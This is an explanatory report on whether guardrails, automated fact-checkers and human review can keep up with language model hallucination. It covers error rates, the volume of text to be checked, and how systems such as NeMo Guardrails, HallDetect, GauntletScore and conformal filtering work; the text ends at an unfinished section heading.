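# Whether guardrails, automated fact-checking and human review can keep pace with language model hallucination

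## Hallucination and the amount of text to be checked

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, using patterns from the text it was trained on. Some of what it writes is false, and the false parts usually sound as fluent and confident as the true ones. Researchers call a statement a hallucination when the model presents it as fact but it is false or unsupported by the source the model was working from. The term remains in common use, although critics, including the computer scientist Mary Shaw, object that it makes a software error sound like an event in a mind.

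The definition covers two faults. The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, an evaluation of 37 Chinese and American models, tests for them separately as "faithful" and "factual" hallucination.

A model makes a faithfulness error when its output departs from a document that the user supplied. According to one article in a test run by Vectara, which sells hallucination-detection software, two to three percent of Americans have panic disorder and 18.1 percent have some type of anxiety disorder. A summary that gave 18.1 percent for panic disorder would contradict the article. A summary that named a particular drug, where the article mentions only "medication", would add to it, and would count as a hallucination even if the drug works.

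A factual error is a claim that is false about the world, regardless of which documents the user supplied. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a 2025 case in which a federal court sanctioned three attorneys after eight of the nine citations from their firm's AI tool turned out to be fictitious. Checking those citations is open-domain checking, because the checker must first find evidence. The panic disorder example needs only grounded checking, since the checker can settle it with the article alone.

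Organisations that rely on language models use three defences against hallucination. A guardrail is a rule or program outside the model that can block, change or pass on the model's input or output. Some guardrails are fixed rules that people write and a program applies. An automated fact-checker, or checking layer, is a guardrail that compares the statements in a text with evidence. In human review, a person reads the output, or the checker's warnings about it, before anyone relies on it.

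By November 2026, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin listed 2,292 court cases, in more than 40 countries, involving content that AI had fabricated or that looked suspect. That September, the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed that a human verify the authorities, quotations and citations in every filing prepared with generative AI. Hobbs and Hinson, who report both facts, think this kind of safeguard cannot scale because it depends on a tired person remembering to check. Their company makes an automated checker, so they have a financial interest in the question. Whether they are right depends partly on how often models make mistakes and how much text there is to check.

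### Counting errors

Measuring hallucination and the amount of text to be checked requires a unit. This section uses the claim, which is the smallest piece of a text that can be true or false by itself. The sentence "The firm, founded in 1998, has its headquarters in Leeds" contains two claims, and one can be wrong while the other is right.

The table below follows 100 claims through a hypothetical checker. Ten of the claims are hallucinations, a number chosen arbitrarily. The checker's error rates are close to those that Hobbs and Hinson measured for two commercial models, each working alone with access to the source document. Both models accepted about 89 percent of the supported claims and caught about 67 percent of the unsupported ones.

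| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated claims | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Sound claims | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all claims that are hallucinations before any check, here 10 percent. The detection rate is the share of hallucinations that the checker flags, here seven out of ten, or 70 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of sound claims that it flags, here ten out of 90, or 11 percent. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are hallucinations, here seven out of 17, or 41 percent. Published comparisons of checkers often use balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound claims not flagged (89 percent here), which comes to about 79 percent.

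A checker's precision depends on how many errors the text contains, as well as on the checker's detection and false-positive rates. If the same checker is used on text with fewer errors, there are fewer hallucinations to find and slightly more sound claims to flag by mistake, so precision falls even though the checker is no worse.

### How often models depart from a source

Vectara has published hallucination rates for language models since 2023. Hobbs and Hinson report that on Vectara's leaderboard of 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent. Newer models did not consistently do better. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6 percent, lower than all four, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

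These percentages apply only to summarising a supplied text. In the test, a model summarises each of more than 7,700 articles from a collection that Vectara keeps private. Its instructions are to use only the information in the passage and to infer nothing. Vectara's detection program then gives every summary a score between 0 and 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. If a model declines to summarise an article, that article is left out of its hallucination rate and lowers a separate "answer rate" instead.

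The models make these errors even though they have the article and are explicitly told to stick to it. The rate does not measure how often a model guesses when it has no source. It also depends a good deal on the articles. About half of Vectara's are difficult, such as a page from a media processor's reference manual, and models do worse on these and on long articles. The rates were much higher after Vectara replaced an older, easier set of 1,000 articles with the present collection. A company that summarises short news items can expect fewer errors than the leaderboard shows, and one that summarises engineering manuals may well see more.

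The detector is itself a model and makes mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper on Vectara's own work, gives the limitations of existing detection methods as the reason for building a second judge, FaithJudge. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents for a model to answer from.) FaithJudge is a language model that uses a pool of hallucinations marked by people, and its tasks include answering questions and turning data into text as well as summarising. Among older models, the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates of 11.94 percent for GPT-4.1 and 6.65 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1's rate is twice its figure on the October leaderboard, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's is close to its figure there, which reverses the order of the two models. But the twelve models on the poster range from about 6 to 21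 percent, much the same span as Vectara's newest four, so the general level of hallucination looks more reliable than the ranking.

Converting a rate per summary to a base rate, which counts claims, also requires an assumption about length. Suppose a summary contains ten claims, each claim has the same independent chance *p* of being a hallucination, and one hallucination makes the summary bad. Then the share of bad summaries is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to Gemini 4 Argon's 12.1 percent gives a *p* of about 1.3 percent, and the range of 6.5 to 19.2 percent becomes roughly 0.7 to 2.1 percent of claims. Real errors probably cluster, with several in one bad summary, which would make the rate per claim higher than these estimates.

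Even so, the base rate is likely to be well below the 10 percent in the table, which greatly lowers precision. With a base rate of 1.3 percent, 1,000 claims contain 13 hallucinations. The table's checker would flag nine of them, along with about 110 sound claims, so about one flag in 13 would be right.

### How much text there is

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Google reports how many tokens pass through its APIs, which let other companies' software use its models. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent, Alphabet, gave the figure as more than 16 billion tokens a minute in *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) and about 22 billion in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports nearly 32 billion for the third quarter, up from 7 billion a year earlier. The rate roughly doubled in two quarters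 and more than quadrupled in a year.

The count covers only one company. In the first-quarter remarks, Pichai described it as "direct API use by our customers", which suggests that it also excludes Google's own search engine and its Gemini app, with more than a billion monthly users.

The number of tokens processed is far too high as a measure of text that anybody reads, because it includes input. Input is everything a person or program sends to the model, including the question, the earlier conversation and any attached files. It grows when the user is an agent, a program that calls a model many times to finish one task and sends back its instructions, files and earlier results at each step.

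The best public figures on this come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach models from dozens of laboratories. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) sorts customers' access keys into agentic and human ones by their behavior, such as how often they use tools and how quickly requests follow one another. The sorting is imperfect, since a person may be closely supervising an "agentic" key, but the difference between the groups is very large. In October, an average agentic request carried 86,200 tokens and an average human one about 3,500. Agentic conversations ran to 112 turns and human ones to six. Input made up 99 percent of agentic usage, and OpenRouter notes that agents reread their own work dozens or even hundreds of times. Agentic keys accounted for 19 percent of all tokens on the service in December 2025 and 79 percent in November 2026, while making only 21 percent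 of the requests.

The amount of output is also a poor measure of how much there is to read. Much of it is code, commands to other software, or reasoning that a model writes out before it answers and that users often don't look at. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compares two models that both scored 53 on the firm's intelligence index. Gemini 4 Argon produced an average of 62,000 output tokens per task, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced 27,000. Gemini 4 Argon used more tokens to reach a similar result, but it didn't give users more than twice as much to read.

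### An estimate of claims per day

No company publishes how many claims its models make to readers, so an estimate has to start from tokens and rest on assumptions. The assumptions that follow are illustrative.

Thirty-two billion tokens a minute is about 46 trillion a day. If 1 percent of them are prose that a person will read, and that prose contains one claim for every 30 tokens (a little over 20 English words), that makes about 15 billion claims a day. A person who takes five minutes to check a claim and works eight hours a day, with no days off, can check 96 claims a day. Checking every claim would therefore take about 160 million people, which is close to the number of people with jobs in the United States. If 1.3 percent of the claims were hallucinations, as in the conversion from Gemini 4 Argon's rate, there would be about 200 million hallucinations to find each day.

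The 1 percent is the weakest of these assumptions, but OpenRouter's figures allow a rough test of it. In the last full week of November, agentic keys used 8.3 tokens for every token used by human keys, so human conversations made up at most about a tenth of the traffic. If the answer makes up a tenth of the tokens in an average human request, it is 350 tokens long, which is plausible for a chatbot's reply. Those answers would then be about 1 percent of all traffic. The output of agents would add a little less than another 1 percent if people read all of it, which they don't. Google's customers may use models differently from OpenRouter's, so the true share could still be several times higher or lower.

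A second estimate starts from the number of users instead of the number of tokens. If each of the Gemini app's billion monthly users read one 300-token answer a day, that app alone would show readers 10 billion claims a day. This estimate is as rough as the first, and the two are similar in size.

The estimate multiplies its assumptions together, so a tenfold error in any one of them changes the number of people by a factor of ten. The table shows the effect of varying the assumptions one at a time, then several together.

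| Assumptions | Claims to check per day | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 1% prose, one claim per 30 tokens, 5 minutes each | 15 billion | 160 million |
| 3% of tokens are prose for readers | 46 billion | 480 million |
| 0.1% of tokens are prose for readers | 1.5 billion | 16 million |
| One claim per 60 tokens | 7.7 billion | 80 million |
| 30 seconds per claim | 15 billion | 16 million |
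| 0.1% prose, one claim per 60 tokens and 30 seconds each | 770 million | 800,000 |
| Starting point, but people check one claim in 100 | 150 million | 1.6 million |

Thirty seconds is reasonable for comparing a number with a document already open on the screen, but far too short for looking up and reading a legal citation, which may take more than five minutes. Even the row with every assumption set low requires 800,000 full-time checkers for a single company's interfaces, so human review of everything is out of reach on any of these assumptions. Checking only one claim in 100, as in the last row, reduces the number of checkers without assuming unrealistic speed, but its usefulness depends on how those claims are chosen. Much of the text hardly needs checking, since an error in a birthday poem, for example, harms nobody. But checking a random 1 percent of claims would leave 99 percent of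 the hallucinations undetected.

Growth in tokens also exaggerates how fast the checking task is growing. OpenRouter handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, 46 times as many. Most of the increase came from agents, whose share of traffic rose from 19 percent to 79 percent. Without them, the weekly total rose from roughly 4.4 trillion tokens to 52 trillion, about twelvefold, and some of that rise will have come from new customers who used to reach the same models by another route. To keep reading the same fraction of this non-agentic text, a team of human reviewers would still have had to grow about twelvefold within a year.

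## How an automated checking layer works

If people cannot read everything a language model writes, programs have to check most of it. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a free toolkit for companies that build chatbots, contains fixed rules and automated fact-checkers.

### Rules written by people

NeMo Guardrails sits between the user and the language model, so every message passes through it. NVIDIA calls each rule a rail, and its *Guardrail Types* lists five places to put one. Input rails inspect the user's message before the model receives it. Retrieval rails filter documents fetched for the model, dialog rails steer the conversation, and execution rails control the model's use of other software. Output rails inspect the reply before the user sees it.

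*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) explains how a developer sets permitted topics. The developer writes a few examples of a kind of message, such as a question about politics, and a rule for responding to it, such as declining to answer. When a message arrives, a language model compares it with the examples and gives it a short label. If the label matches a rule, the program follows the rule. The developer can also supply the exact words of the reply, so that the model cannot make anything up. Another rule in the paper sends questions about arithmetic and distances to WolframAlpha, a calculation service, and the model only puts the result into a sentence.

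Some rules check only the form of the text. A program can require a citation in every paragraph of a legal brief, or reject a date that has no year. These checks take a fraction of a second and need no language model, but false text can easily pass them. For example, a citation to a nonexistent case can have a correctly formatted volume and page number.

Rules also cover only what their writers foresaw. Before language models, chatbot designers listed every intention a user might have and every reply the program could give. Rebedea and colleagues call those systems rigid and say they took a lot of human effort to design and update. NeMo reduces that effort by letting the model fill gaps. A developer who has written the steps for booking a bus ticket can expect the model to generate similar steps for booking a flight. But no person has approved the generated steps, so they lack the certainty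 that made rules attractive. This approach also needs extra model calls, which in 2023 made a reply about three times as slow and expensive.

NeMo's own fact-checker has the same limitation, because it runs only on the kinds of question a developer has chosen. An example in NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* switches on a hallucination check for all questions about people, which NVIDIA considers more likely to produce false statements. If that is the only rule, a false statement about a company reaches the user unchecked.

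The work of writing rules therefore grows with the number of topics, but hardly at all with the number of messages. That suits a bank's customer-service line, where the topics are few and change slowly. A general-purpose chatbot has no short, stable list of topics to write rules for.

### One answer through a fact-checker

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe a checker called HallDetect and trace its steps on an invented news story. In the story, a city council approves a transit plan that includes $4.2 million to extend a light-rail line by three stations. Mayor Lena Ortiz predicts that the expansion will shorten commutes by about fifteen minutes, and a council member, David Hsu, votes against it. Suppose that a language model summarises the story in two sentences, adapted here from the paper's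 example:

> The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the light-rail line, a long-overdue step that Mayor Ortiz opposed. It will have underground parking at the new stations.

The summary attributes Hsu's opposition to the mayor and invents the parking. A checker usually begins by having a language model split the text into claims:

- The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the light-rail line.
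- The plan was long overdue.
- Mayor Ortiz opposed the plan.
- It will have underground parking at the new stations.

The last claim has lost some of its context. Without the sentence before it, "it" could mean the plan, the line or something else, and "the new stations" could be anywhere. Oukelmoun and colleagues call this the main bottleneck in their system, because a sound claim can look like a contradiction when a pronoun is separated from its noun. They still tell the splitter to copy claims word for word. Rewriting each claim to make sense alone could restore the context, but the model might also correct errors as it rewrote. If the splitter changed "opposed" to "supported", the checker would approve a claim that the summary never made.

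Splitting can also lose the connection between claims. In "The mayor backed the plan, so the council approved it", both claims may be true even if no evidence shows that one led to the other. For this reason, OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024) recommends judging the whole message as well as each sentence. HallDetect extracts at most ten claims from an answer, however long it is, so any others go unchecked.

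Next, the checker must identify the claims it can test. "Long overdue" is an opinion. GauntletScore, the commercial checker built by Hobbs and Hinson, lists opinions and forecasts in its report but doesn't score them. The boundary between opinion and fact is not always clear. If the city had promised the extension by 2020, "long overdue" would be a factual claim, and a checker that classified it as an opinion would not test it.

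The checker compares the remaining claims with evidence, which here is the news story. Comparing a claim with a whole document can miss a small error. This story, for example, is about an expansion that went ahead, which broadly fits the summary. HallDetect therefore also compares each claim with smaller pieces of the source, down to single sentences. The eight-sentence story yields 23 pieces, and no document yields more than 31.

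When nobody has supplied a source, the checker must find one, typically by searching the web. The search may return a page about someone else with the same name, or a page that repeats the error, and then the checker will reach the wrong verdict even if it judges the evidence perfectly. Searching also takes time, so *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches only when the checking model seems uncertain. The method measures the gap between the probabilities the model gives to "true" and "false". It also has the model explain the claim twice, first assuming it is true and then assuming it is false, and measures whether the explanations agree. Given "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a model that has learned the correct answer will mention Canberra in both explanations.

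If the verdict is firm and the explanations agree, the system accepts the verdict without searching. If the verdict is firm but the explanations conflict, it searches for the disputed point. If the explanations agree but the verdict is weak, the model first works out what information is missing. If the verdict is weak and the explanations conflict, the system searches in several rounds. Skipping the search is risky because a model that has learned a common misconception can give a firm verdict and consistent explanations that are wrong.

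The checker then judges each claim. HallDetect uses a small model that estimates the probability that a passage supports a claim and the probability that it contradicts it. The claim's score is the highest support found in any piece of the source minus the highest contradiction found in any piece. Oukelmoun and colleagues give these illustrative values:

| Claim | Highest support | Highest contradiction | Score |
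|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved the $4.2 million plan | 0.93 | 0.04 | +0.89 |
| Mayor Ortiz opposed the expansion | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The new stations will have underground parking | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

The parking claim fails because nothing in the story supports it. Nothing clearly contradicts it either, so a checker that looked only for contradictions would probably miss it. The claim about the mayor is less clear-cut than its score suggests. The story never states her position, so the model has to infer it from her prediction about commutes. A stricter judge might call the claim unsupported instead of contradicted.

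The way these verdicts are combined into one for the whole answer determines how much a single error matters. An average can hide an error. For example, nine claims at +0.89 and one at −0.68 average +0.73. HallDetect takes a geometric mean, which gives weak claims more weight, and flags the whole answer if any claim scores zero or below. This is much stricter than averaging, but the chance of a false alarm rises with the number of claims. With the 11 percent false-positive rate used in the earlier table, and assuming independent errors, an answer with ten sound claims would have a 69 percent chance of at least one false flag.

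Finally, the system must act on the verdict. NeMo's fact-checking rail scores a reply from 0 to 1 and blocks it if the score is below 0.5. Its hallucination rail can either replace the reply with "I don't know the answer to that" or send it with a warning. A developer must also decide what happens when the checker fails. If the judging model reaches its token limit before giving a verdict, NeMo blocks the reply.

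Other systems keep part of the answer. Deleting the two failed claims would leave the reader with the council's decision, which is true and useful. A model could instead rewrite the faulty sentences, but the new version can contain new errors and needs another check. Or the system can send the answer to a person, along with the failed claims and the sentences that count against them, so the reviewer doesn't have to reread the whole story.

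### The signal behind a verdict

HallDetect's judge is an entailment model. Researchers train such models on pairs of sentences to classify whether one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The one in HallDetect has 435 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so it is far smaller than a chatbot. It gives its result without writing any text. It holds little information about the world, so it is useful only when it has a source to check against. MiniCheck, a checker that Liyan Tang and colleagues published in 2024, made small models more attractive for this work. They trained it on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims, and it matched GPT-4, a much larger model, at checking claims against documents.

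Many checkers use a general-purpose language model as the judge instead. NeMo gives the model the evidence and the reply, and instructs it to answer yes or no to whether the evidence supports the reply. This kind of judge can handle longer and more complicated material, but its verdict depends on how the developer words the instructions. It also has biases, including one toward text it generated itself.

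Two well-known early systems, FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024), use language models as judges at the end of the pipeline described above. FActScore splits a biography into small facts and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE checks the claims in a long answer through repeated searches. Later checkers still use methods that these two systems established.

A checker can also look for disagreement between several answers from the same model. SelfCheckGPT, introduced in 2023, asks a model the same question several times. A date of birth that the model has learned well should stay the same across answers, while a made-up one will probably change. NeMo includes a version that takes two extra answers by default and has a language model judge whether they agree with the original. The method can be used when there is no document to check the answer against.

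The difficulty is that two answers can differ in wording and agree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by grouping the answers by meaning before they measure disagreement. Two answers belong in the same group if each follows from the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Their measure for a question *x* is

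SE(*x*) = −Σ P(*c* | *x*) log P(*c* | *x*),

where the sum runs over the groups *c*, and P(*c* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives an answer in that group. A simpler version estimates this probability as the group's share of the sampled answers. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0, and if all ten differ it is about 2.3 (using natural logarithms). One of the paper's examples is the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for which a model sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. A split of seven answers to three would give an entropy of about 0.61.

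The grouping can go wrong. A model asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The program put these answers in separate groups and wrongly counted the difference as uncertainty. Long answers need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split the biography into claims, generate questions that each claim would answer, and measure how much the model's answers to those questions vary.

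No method based on disagreement can catch an error the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and apply their method only to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A misconception the model learned from its training data would score 0, the same as a well-known fact.

Probes use information that never appears in the text. As a model processes a question, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher can collect activations from questions the model answered correctly and incorrectly, then train a simple classifier, the probe, to tell them apart. Farquhar and colleagues used a probe for comparison and found it did worse on questions unlike those in its training set. A probe also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model through an API usually doesn't have.

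Some claims are best checked by looking them up. A program can search a legal database for a cited case, or a company register for a firm's date of incorporation. The result is easy to explain and doesn't depend on a language model's judgment, but it may verify only part of a claim. Hobbs and Hinson describe an AI-drafted message that credited an attorney with an appellate decision he had written about but never litigated. A search that only confirmed the decision existed would have missed the error.

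### Decision models

During 2026, several companies released decision models, which are built to answer closed questions. TypeSafe announced the first prominent one, Jev, on 15 September, and Hobbs and Hinson list others from Cloudflare, Perplexity, Liquid AI and Bespoke Labs. A developer gives a decision model a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and it returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. In fact-checking, the text might be the news story, and the question might be whether the story supports the claim that Mayor Ortiz opposed the expansion.

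Rastogi and Saravia (2026), in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, explain how the openly documented models work. In Bespoke Labs' Nimble, each possible answer has a letter. An ordinary language model reads the text and the question, and calculates how likely each letter is to come next, just as it would before writing a word. Nimble takes the scores for the permitted letters and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. If *z*ₖ is the score of answer *k*, its probability is

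*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

The number *T*, called the temperature, is set after training. A higher temperature moves the probabilities closer together without changing which answer is most likely. For example, scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" give "yes" a probability of 88 percent when *T* is 1, and 73 percent when *T* is 2.

Other designs replace the letter scores with an additional network, but the choice of design seems to matter little. Rastogi and Saravia trained five designs on the same small language model, and all reached between 81.3 and 82.0 percent accuracy on the kinds of data they had trained on. Using a larger language model added four points, and eleven on unfamiliar data. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) likewise found that ordinary open models, without any special training, performed about as well as Jev. A decision model is therefore best understood as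 a language model that gives a decision without generating text, which makes it fast and cheap to run, but it can still misread a document.

A company could use the probability to accept confident verdicts and pass doubtful ones to a larger model, as Do Rosario and Atef (2026) do in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*. This works best when the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given an 80 percent probability are right about 80 percent of the time. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, TypeSafe aims for calibration when it trains Jev.

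The evidence on calibration is mixed. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), Perplexity's Decider was right 97 percent of the time when it gave its answer a probability of at least 0.9. For answers between 0.7 and 0.8, it was right only 58 percent of the time, though there were just 55 of them. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports that Jev's probabilities rank answers to yes/no questions well, but that 0.5 is a poor cut-off between yes and no. A developer who uses such a model should therefore choose the cut-off by testing it on examples with known answers.

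### GauntletScore: several readers and a fixed rule

GauntletScore relies on more than one model, each of which Hobbs and Hinson call a reader. In their published test, Readers A and B were commercial decision models and Reader C was a larger general-purpose model, each from a different provider.

A fast model first classifies the claim and identifies which parts need checking. The system then turns each part into a closed question and puts it to the readers separately. It stores every answer in a ledger with the reader's name, the source and the strength of the answer, so someone can later trace how it reached a verdict.

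A fixed formula based on Bayes' rule combines the answers. It starts from even odds that the claim is true. Each answer multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the answer would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The formula limits every ratio so that no single answer can decide the result, and a partial answer moves the odds less than a full one. Evidence with a common origin counts only once. A claim with several parts is true only if every part is true.

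Hobbs and Hinson have not published the limits, but an invented limit of ten to one illustrates their effect. One strong answer in favour raises the odds from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of 91 percent. A second, independent answer raises them to 100:1, or 99 percent. If both answers rest on the same press release, the odds stay at 10:1.

Starting at even odds makes the system score claims lower than the base rate justifies. If only 1.3 percent of claims are hallucinations, as in the earlier conversion from Vectara's figures, the odds that a random claim is sound are about 76:1 before checking. A ten-to-one answer against the claim would still leave an 88 percent chance that it is sound. From even odds, the same answer leaves only a 9 percent chance. A pharmaceutical company may want a system that approves no claim without supporting evidence, but the resulting score is not the chance that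 a claim in ordinary text is true.

The system counts a contradiction only when two readers agree on it. Suppose Reader A finds that the news story contradicts the claim about Mayor Ortiz, while Reader B finds only that the story doesn't state her view. The system then consults Reader C, a step it skips only when A and B both find a claim supported with high confidence. If C also finds a contradiction, the contradiction stands. If the readers remain divided, a weighted vote decides.

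After the scoring, the system applies two more rules. It compares the numbers in the claim with those in the source, and it does not confirm a claim that Readers A and B both doubted when they read it as a whole. The final verdict is a level, such as "Confirmed", "Probably true" or "Leans true".

The two-reader rule protects a sound claim when one reader mistakenly reports a contradiction, but not when the claim gets too little support. In the published test, anything below "Confirmed" counted as unsupported, even if no reader had found a contradiction. The test also covered only claims with a supplied document. GauntletScore can normally search the web and give some sources more weight, but Hobbs and Hinson switched those functions off. They keep the code, the instructions to the readers and the readers' identities secret, so outsiders can verify the score but cannot rerun the system.

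### Conformal filtering: a threshold with a guarantee

GauntletScore's designers chose its thresholds by trying them on a set of development examples. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a system that splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score, deletes the low-scoring claims and merges the rest into a new answer. The system has a mathematical guarantee because its deletion threshold is chosen with a method adapted from conformal prediction, a statistical technique.

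The user chooses an acceptable error rate, α. If α is 0.2, at least 80 percent of filtered answers should contain no false claim. Someone then collects *n* questions with the model's answers, known as the calibration set, and labels every claim in the answers true or false. For each answer, the procedure records the score of the highest-scoring false claim. If the system keeps only claims that score above the threshold, this score is the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim from that answer. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible value.

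The procedure sorts these *n* values from lowest to highest and takes the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose there are nine calibration answers with these values:

0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90

With α at 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the threshold is 0.70. If the support values in the HallDetect table served as confidence scores, the filter would keep the claim about the council (0.93) and delete those about the mayor (0.18) and the parking (0.06).

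The guarantee for a new answer is

P(every claim that remains is true) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof starts with the highest-scoring false claim in the new answer, although nobody knows which claim that is. If the new question comes from the same mix as the nine calibration questions, this claim's score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions when all ten scores are sorted. It therefore has an eight in ten chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest calibration score, 0.70. In that case the filter deletes the claim and every other false claim in the answer, because the others have lower scores.

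By the same argument, a small calibration set limits how strong the guarantee can be. The method requires α to be at least 1/(*n* + 1), so nine examples cannot support a guarantee above 90 percent, and a 99 percent guarantee needs at least 99 examples.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are random, but the filter then has to delete far more true claims to get rid of the false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto got their best results by having GPT-4 write five more answers to each question and counting how many contained the same claim. This method uses the idea behind SelfCheckGPT to decide the order in which the filter removes claims.

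An empty answer counts as correct, since it contains no false claims. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 described four people named John Estes, and the filter removed all but the blues musician. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, argue that researchers should therefore also report how many answers are not empty after filtering, and whether enough remains to answer the question.

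The guarantee is also an average over questions. If easy and hard questions were equally common, a filter could meet an 80 percent target by leaving 98 percent of answers to easy questions free of error but only 62 percent of answers to hard ones. For a user who asks mostly hard questions, the share of error-free answers would be well below 80 percent.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. The most demanding is that the new questions and the calibration questions are exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same mix and their order carries no information. If a company calibrates its filter on questions about famous people, but its customers ask about obscure ones, the proof no longer applies. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee broke down under this kind of change.

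The labels must also be accurate, because the guarantee covers only what the labellers regard as true. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves after finding extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. Chen and colleagues used a language model for most of the labelling and compared a sample of its labels with human judgments. The program that merges the surviving claims must not add or drop any, but it is usually a language model, so it can hallucinate too.

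Later papers address cases where deletion works badly. Removing one step of a mathematical solution may leave the next without a basis, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) selects claims that are coherent together as well as true. Deleting the only claim in an answer leaves nothing, so *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) makes the claim less specific instead, for example by giving Abraham Lincoln's birthplace as Kentucky rather than a particular farm. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates the choice of whole answers, with the option to abstain, to avoid cutting pieces out of a finished text.

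Conformal filtering needs people mainly to label the calibration set. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled answers to 50 questions from each of three collections, and the resulting threshold could then filter any number of answers. People have to label a new set when the mix of questions changes or the company switches to a new model.

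## Four views on whether checking can keep pace

All of these systems still need people to write rules, label examples or decide what to do about a flagged claim. Researchers, companies and courts disagree about how much work that leaves and whether there are enough people to do it. Some expect programs to do nearly all the checking. Others expect checking to fall further behind because false text is so easy to produce. Courts want a named person to verify the text, regardless of which software wrote it. Some researchers would rather change the models so that they make fewer errors.

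### Programs can do the checking

In *Manual fact-checking is over*, the digital-literacy researcher Mike Caulfield (2026) describes running an AI agent on 82 photographs circulating on X. Some were authentic, some were fake, and some were real pictures with misleading descriptions. He had built the agent in about a month, drawing on eight years of work on automated fact-checking, and had tuned it on a couple of hundred other examples. He left it running overnight, and it was just finishing the next morning.

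One picture supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also spotted green Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them, and found an announcement that the Xbox version would reach North American shops in June 2005. Another picture showed the actor John Cena in a red floral dress he had supposedly worn in public. The agent traced it to a 2023 press photograph of Cena on a film set in a T-shirt and miniskirt, and matched the truck and white car in the background of both.

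Caulfield read all 82 reports and thought them far beyond what most people could do. He argues that few fact-checkers would have found the Xbox release date. Many of the other reports reused older fact-checks, but he points out that most fact-checking does too, and that a person can work for an hour before discovering that someone has already covered the topic. He predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a process that AI mostly runs in batches.

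This test is better evidence of speed than of accuracy. Caulfield was judging his own agent, and he doesn't report how many mistakes it made or how well people did on the same photographs. The agent also couldn't detect SynthID, an invisible watermark in many AI-made images, so he added that check by hand to a couple of the reports, which took about 30 seconds. Checking by hand is manageable for 82 photographs, but the earlier estimate for Google's interfaces alone was 15 billion claims a day.

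Hobbs and Hinson argue more generally for automation. Readers used to take fluent, well-organised writing as a sign that somebody had done the work, but language models now produce such writing without the work, so readers can't tell from the writing which sentences to check. In their own example, the message that credited an attorney with a case he never litigated read naturally, so it went out unchecked, and their engine flagged it only later. They therefore want a program, rather than a tired person, to compare each claim with its evidence every time.

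Both authors are founders and shareholders of Genstrata, the company that sells GauntletScore and paid for the research. Their published test compares the product with other programs, so it can't show whether a program checks better than a tired person. They are working on a separate study that compares GauntletScore's verdicts with those of human evaluators.

### Checking falls behind

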